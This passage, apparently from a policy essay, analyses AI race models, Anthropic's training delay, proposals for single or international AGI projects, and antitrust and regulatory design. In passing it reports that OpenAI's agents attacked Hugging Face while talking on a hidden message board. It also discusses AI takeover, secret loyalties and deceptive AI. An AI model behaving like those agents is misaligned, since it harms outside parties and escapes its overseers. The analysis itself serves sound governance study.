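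Publication would also put all the labs on the same technical path. That does no harm in Gan's model, but if one success is enough, it could remove the benefit of having several labs.

### Which of these numbers are assumptions

Gan takes the 75% risk for three racing labs as an input, along with the 18-month takeoff and the number of labs, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, and chooses κ to match. The size of the prize, the discount rate and the growth of computing power are assumptions too. From these inputs, the model calculates how far the risk moves from 75% when the number of labs or the rules change.

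When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk at full speed, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, the model doesn't fit labs that spend only half their computing on research, because the wait for their money would already be enough to make them go faster. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

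The table also assumes that each lab's hazard shrinks as labs are added, so the total danger at a given pace stays the same. Risk rises only because the labs speed up. Gan also tries giving each lab its own fixed hazard. The pressure on each lab then peaks at three labs and eases slightly with more, but total risk still rises with every added lab from one to five because each brings its own danger. Adding a fourth lab would raise the risk from 75% to 84% if all four kept the same pace. They would slow down a little, so the actual figure is somewhat lower.

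### Where variety comes in

None of these race models includes a benefit from variety. Labs in them choose how fast or how carefully to work, but not what kind of system to build. In Gan's model, a fourth lab with a completely different method is only a fourth source of danger, because its success can't protect anyone from the other three.

We can still use the models to calculate how much racing could raise each lab's risk before it outweighed the benefit of variety. In the one-success case, one careful lab working alone has a 20% chance of failing. If three labs race instead, each may be more likely to fail. If their failures are independent, each lab's chance of failing could rise to 58% before the three together became more dangerous than the single careful lab. If their failures are as correlated as the mistakes of today's AI models, it could rise only to about 35%. In a one-failure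 case, variety provides no such margin.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding whether to release their AI immediately or test it first. The model represents variety by how correlated the safety of their technologies is. The higher the correlation, the more likely the firms are to release immediately.

Suppose two rival firms each have a technology with a 40% chance of being unsafe, and a firm that waits always finds out whether it is. Releasing immediately earns 1 if the technology is safe and loses 2.2 if it isn't, so it averages −0.28. If both technologies are safe, releasing first also raises the firm's share of a later market worth 2 from 50% to 80%. If the rival's technology is unsafe, the rival never enters and the head start is worth nothing. When the technologies are independent, both are safe 36% of the time, so the head start is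 worth 2 × 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. That is less than the expected loss of 0.28, so the firm waits. With a correlation of 0.5, both are safe 48% of the time, and the head start is worth 0.29, which is enough to make the firm rush.

Conitzer's tenants lit candles because a shared risk made holding back pointless, while these firms rush because they expect to succeed together and then compete. In both cases, making the technologies less alike weakens a reason to race, and this benefit remains when even one failure would be unacceptable. When testing is poor, however, correlation can slow firms down, because each may prefer to let a similar rival go first. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, so their results fit ordinary accidents better than an existential catastrophe.

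### Whether labs compete on safety

Anthropic has long argued that competition can make labs safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top", in which a lab shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially, and AI companies start to compete on safety. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, is less certain that competition improves safety, and expects some business strategies to increase customers' demand for safety and others to reduce it.

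Customers have good reasons to pay for some kinds of safety. A bank, for example, doesn't want an AI agent that leaks its files. But choosing the most careful lab hardly protects the bank from a catastrophe that any lab could cause, so the market rewards labs much less for preventing such catastrophes.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what competition on safety could achieve. If every lab used 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, about as much as if there were one fewer lab. The gain is limited because the labs respond by racing faster and move all their remaining computing into capability research. Competition on safety could also make being first matter less, if customers waited for the system they trusted most. Halving the sensitivity of the contest in the model lowers the risk to 49%.

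A little evidence suggests that investors don't punish caution. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced a training delay in November. One morning's trading doesn't show much, though. The delay didn't affect the models Anthropic was already selling (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

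Amodei's change of mind is stronger evidence that competition on safety isn't enough. He wrote in September that labs must slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for anyone else, but Amodei thought the labs would have to coordinate to set common limits on speed, in some cases with government support.

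### A safety-minded lab as a hedge or an accelerant

People inside the labs describe the same trap as the economists. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By mid-September the statement had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

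Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common rules simply because the rules relieve them of pressure to cut corners. The statement is therefore better evidence that this pressure exists than that any particular lab is unusually responsible.

Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. According to Rojas, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to safety projects. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days before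 using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Pretraining stopped for six weeks while the rest of the research went on. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this pause delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Amodei, however, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

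The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic maintained it throughout the takeoff. Lifland expects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

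By Gan's figures, a three-day delay by every lab would lower a 75% risk by about 0.2 percentage points, and a delay by one lab alone would lower it by about a third as much. The transfer of staff may matter more than the lost days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post similarly argues that the delay is only one of several sacrifices Anthropic is making.

Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was milder about Anthropic's earlier changes of pace. He told Fortune (2026) in September that they were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

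Voluntary restraint is also easy to abandon. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing new ones, if safety measures lagged behind capabilities.

Whether a safety-minded lab reduces risk or speeds up the race depends partly on what would have happened without it. If its researchers and money would otherwise have gone to an equally fast but less careful lab, the number of competitors is the same either way, and the careful lab is the better one to have. If it is an additional lab, moving from two racing labs to three raises risk by 22 percentage points in Gan's table.

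Restraint by such a lab recovers much of that cost but probably not all of it. When one of Gan's three labs slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut capability research from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab's own hazard nearly disappearing. The risk would be about 61% even if the others didn't react. With just two labs it would be 53%, so in this model a lab that almost stops is about as good as one that never existed. (The comparison is rough, because Gan gives each lab a larger share of the hazard when there are only two.)

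Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that a credible commitment to go slowly will make rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other business, and with four labs the threshold rises to eight times. Below those thresholds, they speed up. A small step like Anthropic's could therefore make rivals either slow down or speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that OpenAI also wants to pace development, but wanting to do so is much easier than delaying a training run.

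A safety-minded lab can also share safety methods with its rivals, which Gan's restrained lab doesn't do. The rivals would use part of the benefit to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive everywhere, the risk at the original pace would fall from 75% to 63%, but the labs would speed up and raise it to 66%.

The lab's presence can also make a common rule more likely. Suppose the lab races like the others, raising the risk from 53% to 75%, and a common rule would be impossible without it. Its presence then lowers the overall risk only if it gives a full common rule at least a 32% chance. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the chance would have to be at least 79%.

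Anthropic would find it hard to meet these thresholds if it is an additional lab and not a replacement for another. It had the top-ranked model in mid-November, so it was helping to set the pace its rivals had to match. It adds little as a technical hedge, because Claude is trained in much the same way as its competitors and makes many of the same mistakes. The best argument for Anthropic is that it replaced a more reckless lab, or that its support will help bring about binding limits on everyone.

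## One project or several

Limits on speed would leave the labs separate. Governments could go further and consolidate them into fewer projects or into one. This would affect the speed of development, how easily someone could steal the most dangerous models, who could use them, and who could stop their owners from abusing them.

### A "CERN for AI"

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage gives a detailed plan for many countries and companies to pool their resources in one civilian AI project. His model is CERN, the physics laboratory whose member countries built and jointly manage expensive scientific instruments. He thinks the people building advanced AI should answer to all of humanity, rather than to one company's shareholders or one country's citizens, because the technology puts everyone at risk.

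He also gives practical reasons for merging. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one lab today, and it may not be the lab with the most capable system. A merged project could put them on the same system, behind one set of defenses. If the project were also far ahead of everyone else, it could take its time on safety, and a small rival couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety.

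Some of these benefits don't require a merger. Separate labs can all use a safety method that one of them publishes. But they can't all employ the same engineer, and they keep many of their methods secret to stay competitive.

Brundage's plan has four steps:

1. **Security.** The members design and build highly secure chips and data centers. They aim for level 5, the highest level in a framework for protecting model weights by the research organization RAND. At present the biggest AI data centers are insecure and the secure ones are small.
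2. **Safety.** Companies attack each other's systems to look for flaws, use AI to speed up safety research, and give outside scientists secure access to the leading models. They also agree on one plan for building more powerful systems, after a public discussion of how much risk to accept. For example, should people accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability?
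3. **Capability.** The members combine their computing power, engineers and secret methods to build AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. **Distribution.** People around the world get access to this AI, or at least to weaker versions of it.

The order matters because a project that pooled everyone's secrets before it was secure would give thieves a better target. In the third step, the members would have to choose one system, or a few, to develop further. The plan is therefore a version of trying several strategies and then moving everything to the winner. It depends on dangerous faults showing up during the second step.

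Nobody would have to give up much at the start. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign commitments that take effect only when enough others have signed. But Brundage doesn't propose stopping AI development outside the project during the first two steps, so the race would continue until the project was clearly in the lead, which might be too late.

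He acknowledges that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and he leaves open how it would handle military uses and commercial rights. He would like the US to lead and every country to join eventually. China would have to join fairly early because of its strength in AI and Taiwan's role in making chips.

### Whether one project would be harder to rob

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is more skeptical. It compares several Western projects, which in practice means American ones, with a single project. It begins with the obvious security advantages of a merger: fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them with, and probably help from the government's best security experts.

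But the single project would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew larger than the separate labs combined, it could also have more employees to bribe and more buildings to break into. And the government could protect several labs too, or make them meet high standards as a condition of doing business. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would make the weights harder to steal but that thieves would try harder. They expect it to do more to stop ordinary criminals than China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

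Critics object that several labs are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose each of three labs has an independent 10% chance of having its model weights stolen. The chance that at least one does is about 27%. A single project would be safer unless the extra attacks it drew nearly tripled its own risk, to more than 27%. More labs also means more people who know how to build the most capable systems and might talk. The 27% figure is too high if the labs use the same chips and security software, because one flaw could then expose all three, and the thefts would tend to happen together. A thief who robs the third-best lab also doesn't get the best model. Still, the objection seems right about AI that would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

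Merging the projects could also bring dangerous AI sooner. Hadshar and Davidson mostly compare one project with several at the same date, but the danger depends more on how capable the AI is. If pooled computing power brought a dangerous capability in two years instead of three, the merged project would have a year less to build its defenses.

### The effect on the race with China

A merger would remove most of the competition among American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. The race models suggest this would slow development, but Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could achieve some of the same slowdown.

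The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose separate American labs would build AGI in 36 months and Chinese ones in 42. If merging brought the American date forward to 30 months, the lead would grow from 6 months to 12, and the project could spend some of that time on safety. But China might merge its own labs in response. If it then finished in 34 months, the American lead would shrink to 4 months. If bureaucracy also canceled out the benefit of the merged American project's extra computing power, China would finish first.

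China could also try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. If American leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it politically harder to pause when a pause mattered most.

Some critics think Hadshar and Davidson underestimate how much a merger would slow progress, and compare it to research on fusion power. Many groups were trying different fusion designs in the 1960s, but most of the money later went to scaling up one design, the tokamak, and progress slowed. Others reply that fusion needed better magnets and materials, and that research became centralized because fusion was hard. If the critics are right, a merger might give safety researchers more time but make a Chinese lead more likely.

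### Access and concentration of power

Competition gives companies a strong reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project could keep its best systems to itself or charge whatever it liked. When those systems can do most of the work people do, people who lose access to them lose much of their ability to earn a living, run a business or resist somebody who has them.

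The leaders of a single project would have no Western rival with comparable AI. They would probably work more closely with the US government than several companies could, if only because there is just one president to work with. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a small group could then seize permanent control. One way would be to train the AI to have a secret loyalty, so that it serves particular people while appearing to serve everyone.

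Brundage shares this worry and proposes to centralize the AI while spreading out the decisions about it. Governments and the public would help set rules for the AI's behavior, and the most important decisions would need approval from many parties. Some decisions could go to randomly chosen people, who would have no stake in any of the companies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and barring the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media.

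They doubt such rules would be enough. A company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive, but a monopoly that sells them only because of a policy can stop when the policy changes. Nobody has shown what would make the project obey its rules once it had enormous power.

Hadshar and Davidson find it "very unclear" whether centralizing AI development would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be worse, because it would concentrate power. They expect China to respond to a merger by speeding up, and they think the US could regulate and protect several labs well enough. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%.

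That last number matters a lot. Suppose that with several projects there is an 8% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 3% chance of permanent dictatorship. Suppose a merger would cut the first chance to 6% and raise the second to 7%.

| Chance of AI takeover with several projects | Total risk with several projects | Total risk after a merger |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 41.8% | 34.9% |

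The merger becomes the better choice when the chance of takeover is above about 15%. People can therefore disagree about consolidation even if they agree completely about its effects. One reason is that a dictator has to be able to control the AI, so dictatorship is a danger only in the worlds where alignment works. (The example is generous to the merger. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would reduce the chance of takeover much at all.)

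### Many possible errors or one

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists other ways a single project could go wrong. It might permanently build in values that much of the world rejects. The competition to lead it might favor ruthless people. The project would probably have fewer people looking for flaws than a whole industry would, so a deceptive AI might fool it more easily. And a nuclear power that feared permanent domination might attack before the project succeeded.

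If a single project chooses what an AI should value, everybody has to live with that choice, whereas several labs can make different mistakes. If a mistake is gradual and visible, such as an AI that pushes its users toward one political view, separate labs are clearly better because people can compare the systems and switch. But if a mistake produces an AI that nobody can control, people may have no chance to switch, and each additional lab is another place where it could happen.

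A single project has only one leader to choose, but a bad choice affects all the most powerful AI. The head of a government project, for example, might owe the job to political loyalty and neither understand nor care about the dangers. With five labs, a bad leader controls only a fifth of the most powerful AI, but the most reckless of the five may have the most influence on what happens, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

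Rival labs can also watch each other. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance that somebody tries to give its AI a secret loyalty, and each rival has an independent 40% chance of detecting the attempt. With n labs, the chance that at least one attempt stays hidden is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.6ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ.

| Labs | Chance that at least one attempt stays hidden |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 3.2% |

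A second lab makes a hidden attempt to take control slightly more likely, because it adds another group of possible plotters but gives each group only one watcher. If rivals detected more than about half of all attempts, a second lab would make a hidden attempt less likely. Rivals could also resist an attempt. Plotters at a single project could take control of everything, but those at one of three labs would face two others with comparable AI.

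It is doubtful how well labs can monitor each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. They tested only models that were already public, whereas a plotter would presumably start with an internal one.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence that outsiders notice things insiders miss. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI staff had seen the agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May but hadn't understood what it meant. Hugging Face was a victim, though, not a rival developer. A single project would have victims too,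 but they might find it harder to get a public answer from a project closely tied to the government.

### If the market produces one winner anyway

Supporters of a single project can reply that competition won't last. Training costs keep rising, and Felstead notes that RAND sees features of a natural monopoly in the market for large AI models, meaning that one company may be able to supply it more cheaply than several. Other parts of the industry are already concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC has a near-monopoly on making advanced chips, and ASML of the Netherlands has an almost total one on a machine needed to make them. If one AI company will win anyway, the choice may be between a private monopoly and a public one with formal checks on its power, and the public one could easily be better.

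Hadshar and Davidson accept that rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but not that only one will be left. Suppose AGI brings in $500 billion and costs $200 billion to train. Two companies that split the revenue equally would get $250 billion each, enough to cover the cost, but three would get only about $167 billion each. So a second company can make a profit whenever total revenue is more than double the cost of training. In November 2026, the three top-ranked models still came from three different companies.

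A more serious possibility is that one lab automates AI research first and uses it to pull far ahead of the rest. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Regulators could also make it sell other labs the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one, after adjusting for better algorithms. That would limit its lead, but it would also put powerful weights in more places, so each buyer would need strong security.

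The government will probably also want control over AGI for national security. It can get a good deal of control through contracts and regulation without merging the AI companies, as it does with defense companies.

### Sharing some things and not others

Most proposals fall between a full merger of AI projects and a free market. They can differ in whether the projects share the technology, the organization or the power to decide.

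| Design | Common | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage's single project | The leading system, computing power, engineers | Decisions, access to weaker versions |
| Shared pretraining | The base model and its safety tests | Post-training, products and sellers |
| Intelsat for AGI | The leading system and a ban on outside rivals | Governments with a vote, data centers |
| Bengio's network | Coordination of the labs | Labs, computing power, systems |
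| Open weights | The model itself | Owners, changes and uses |

In the shared pretraining design, which Hadshar and Davidson offer as an example, one closely watched project would do only the pretraining and safety testing. Private companies would do the post-training and sell the results. The project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or use its best AI for lobbying, and nobody in the West would race it to pretrain a bigger model.

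However, every company's product would inherit the faults of the same base model. The race could also move to post-training, which now gives developers much of their improvement. To prevent that, regulators would have to limit what companies could add to the base model, and the stricter the limits, the less variety the design would preserve.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill describes an international version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the organization that set up the first global communications satellite network. Its nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries, including China, could join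 later.

The project would pay one or more existing companies to develop AGI, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Non-member countries that didn't train their own frontier models would get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty.

MacAskill would give the US 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. He thinks the US wouldn't accept less. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would have 15% between them, so the US and all eight together would have 67%, just over two-thirds.

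The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* has a weaker rule, with no separate vote of the founders. Companies and countries could together buy up to 23% of the shares, but the companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. The requirement for six founders is therefore the more important check and would need to be in the treaty.

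Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and no one could decrypt the model unless six founders agreed. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. In a simple version for two people, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one other point on the line. Together the two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point reveals nothing because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. With a curve that takes six points to determine, any six of nine founders could recover the secret, while any five would learn nothing.

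This protects the weights while they are in storage. But running a model normally requires decrypting it, and half the data centers would be in the US. Special chips could keep the weights protected during use, but Brundage notes that the protected parts of today's chips are too small for a full-size model. MacAskill therefore adds kill switches, so that the other founders could shut down the data centers if the US tried to take over the project. If one government could use the switches alone, it could also disrupt the project at a dangerous moment or threaten to.

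Intelsat lost its monopoly. It faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatized it in 2001, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Losing the monopoly did the world no harm, but an AGI project that lost its lead in the same way would also lose the time it had counted on for safety.

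MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less explosively than he had feared, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would make a monopoly less necessary.

### A network of nonprofit labs

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a coordinated network of nonprofit labs. Each lab could train its own system on its own computers at about the same time, so that no lab would have the only powerful AI.

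A network of labs keeps the most variety among developers of the most capable systems, but only if the labs use different methods. If they all use the usual methods, people would mainly gain a choice of owners. Like any group of separate projects, a network is safer than a single project only if the safe labs can contain one that fails.

Being a nonprofit doesn't guarantee much either. OpenAI began as one and set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the company has since turned its commercial goals from a means into an end. A network would need enough public money to keep its members from doing the same.

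### Releasing the weights

A developer can also spread power by publishing a model's weights, so that anyone with enough computing hardware can run and change the model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that supporters value this because no single company controls who uses the model or how. Researchers can study open models more freely than closed ones.

Amodei objects that a developer who has released a model's weights can no longer cut off a user, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Critics of the big labs, such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, reply that rules against open models could protect those labs from competition. Both points can be true, since rules that address a real danger can also benefit a company commercially.

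Releasing a model's weights openly spreads control much more than it diversifies technical risk. If a thousand organizations run the same weights, each controls its own copy, but all the copies start with the same hidden faults. In the experiment with a betting market, ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Users can make their copies different, but some will do it by removing the safeguards.

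Labs cannot take back a model once they release it, so withholding it for now keeps both options open. Brundage makes open release the last step of his plan, and would probably limit it to weaker models unless advanced AI had first helped society defend itself. That seems sensible for the most capable models, but the argument for waiting is much weaker for models that add little to what people can already download.

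### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Labs could also consolidate without a government plan if those behind agreed to help the leader. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that the promise would usually apply once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

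OpenAI didn't define "safety-conscious project" in its promise, and a lab that thinks it is the most careful one will rarely decide that a rival deserves its help. The wording suits a race with one clear leader, but if two labs each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, it isn't obvious which should stop.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still holds in 2026. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* and didn't repeat the promise. He wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

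But OpenAI never formally withdrew the Charter. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would need to be to bind the company legally. The attorneys general can still sue OpenAI if it breaks its agreements with them. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the promise still stands and explain how it would work in practice.

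### What competition law allows

Keeping the promise might be illegal. The Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that restrain trade, and American courts normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering their benefits. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But a rival would have to agree to be assisted, and a court might see the arrangement as two competitors agreeing to produce less.

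Agreements to pause have the same problem. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme in which labs pause when somebody's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- If each lab makes its own decision, there is little legal risk.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
- If each lab instead makes a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, a court might be more willing to weigh the benefits, but one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output.
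- If a law requires the pause, the labs don't violate antitrust law by obeying it.

A full merger would face a separate ban on mergers that harm competition. Brundage suspects that a CERN for AI would need special permission from governments, because antitrust law has no exception for safety. Labs may avoid even legal cooperation for fear of a lawsuit, since federal agencies, state governments and private companies can all sue. Congress could remove much of that fear by saying which kinds of safety cooperation it allows, or by ordering the pause itself, but an American law wouldn't make a Chinese lab stop.

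## Different rules in different countries

Nobody knows which AI rules are safest, and a mistake in a single worldwide rulebook would apply everywhere. Separate national laws avoid that problem, but people who worry about AI often see them as an obstacle because a strict country can't control what happens in a lax one. Whether several regimes are safer than one depends largely on how far the damage spreads when a project fails.

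### Two regions and an uncertain choice of rules

Suppose two regions each run one AGI project, and each region chooses either strict or permissive rules. There is a 60% chance that strict rules are safer. They could be less safe if they push the work into secret military programs or keep safety researchers from studying advanced systems. A project has a 5% chance of failing under the safer rules and 30% under the less safe ones. For any set of rules, the two projects fail independently.

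| Rules | At least one region fails | Both fail | Expected share of the future lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 26.25% | 3.75% | 15% |
| One strict, one permissive | 33.5% | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| Both permissive | 34.5% | 5.5% | 20% |

(The last column assumes that half the future depends on each region and that failures don't spread.)

With one region of each kind, exactly one always has the right rules, so the chance that both fail is 5% × 30% = 1.5%. If both are strict, there is a 40% chance that both have the wrong rules, and that case accounts for nearly all of the 3.75% chance that both fail.

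If one failure would ruin everyone, both regions should be strict. If a failure would harm only the region where it happened, different rules give humanity the best chance of surviving somewhere, though strict rules in both regions still save more of the future on average.

In intermediate cases, a failure in one region has some chance of spreading and destroying the other. Different rules then lower the chance of losing everything only if the chance of it spreading is below about 24%. For a pandemic or an escaped AI system, the chance of spreading could easily be higher.

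The safer choice also depends on how confident we are in the strict rules. In the one-failure case, strict rules everywhere are safer than a mixture if they have more than a 42% chance of being right. If one surviving region is enough, the threshold rises to 86%. Even if nobody knew which rules were better, choosing one set by coin toss and applying it everywhere would be safer in the one-failure case than having one region of each kind (a 30.4% risk compared with 33.5%).

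### Safe banks and a fragile banking system

Rules that make each project safer can still make the projects more likely to fail together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem in models of banking. A bank that spreads its money over several kinds of assets is less likely to fail. But if many banks spread their money in the same way, the chance of several failing at once can rise, and the damage to the economy tends to grow faster than the number of failed banks.

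For example, suppose a bank fails if it loses at least 10% of its money in a year. There are two assets, and each independently has an 85% chance of losing nothing, a 10% chance of losing 12% of its value and a 5% chance of losing 30%.

| | Each bank's chance of failing | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 15% | 2.25% | 27.75% |
| Both banks hold half of each asset | 10.75% | 10.75% | 10.75% |

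A bank that holds both assets can survive a 12% loss on one of them, because it loses only 6% overall. But a 30% loss on either asset now brings down both banks. Each bank is less likely to fail, but the two are almost five times as likely to fail together. The Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes this as a basic dilemma for regulators. Because the chance of at least one failure has fallen, it is a dilemma only if the economy can cope with one failure much better than with two.

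Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. An AI law could similarly require every lab to use several layers of protection without requiring the same ones. In insurance, the EU's Solvency II rules have won praise for reducing insurers' risks, but *A simulation of the insurance industry* examines the danger of many insurers relying on the same risk models.

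### One regulator for the whole world

A single international regulator could keep rules from working against each other. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give an example from environmental law. From 1987, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged companies to switch to gases called HFCs, which created a problem for climate policy because they strongly warm the planet. Countries took decades to agree on a correction. With AI, one body might encourage developers to publish their models for the sake of openness while another tried to stop dangerous models from spreading. A single body would also spare small countries from sending scarce experts to many meetings.

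The main practical objection is that large agreements take a long time. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Talks on autonomous weapons have been slower still. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in November to start developing rules, but they haven't decided whether the rules will be binding.

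A bad design also does more harm under centralization. Companies that want to weaken the rules have only one body to lobby, and a body that does little can still block a better one. Separate bodies would all have to fail at once to do the same damage. But Cihon and colleagues point out that powerful companies can afford to send lobbyists to every body, while smaller groups can't, so having several bodies doesn't necessarily prevent capture. They conclude that the design matters more than the number of bodies, and that making a bad design permanent could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Expiry dates and regular renegotiation would help avoid this.

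The economist Robin Hanson is more worried about permanence. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he accepts that global governance can prevent wars between countries and deal with shared problems such as climate change, but he calls it "a single point of failure for the globe". A world government might also decay with age. Large software systems become harder to change as their parts come to depend on each other, until somebody replaces them, but it isn't clear who could replace a world government.

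A world government's competence might not help if it had the wrong goals. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines one whose goals are to preserve itself and please its residents. It might keep rivals from emerging while humanity lived comfortably but shrank toward extinction. According to *Singleton*, a world government would make most existential risks easier to manage, but a stable tyranny supported by mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk.

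These warnings about world government apply only partly to an AI treaty, which could be much narrower. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centers without watching everyone's private life. But the worry about a worldwide mistake applies to a narrow treaty too.

### Nearly 200 countries, far fewer experiments

Different governments may still adopt similar policies. In *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson (2020) argues that regulators around the world copy each other on nuclear power, aircraft, radio frequencies and human cloning. He complains that during the COVID-19 pandemic no country allowed challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. He thinks regulators mostly follow an international elite, partly because a regulator who departs from the usual policy gets more blame if something goes wrong.

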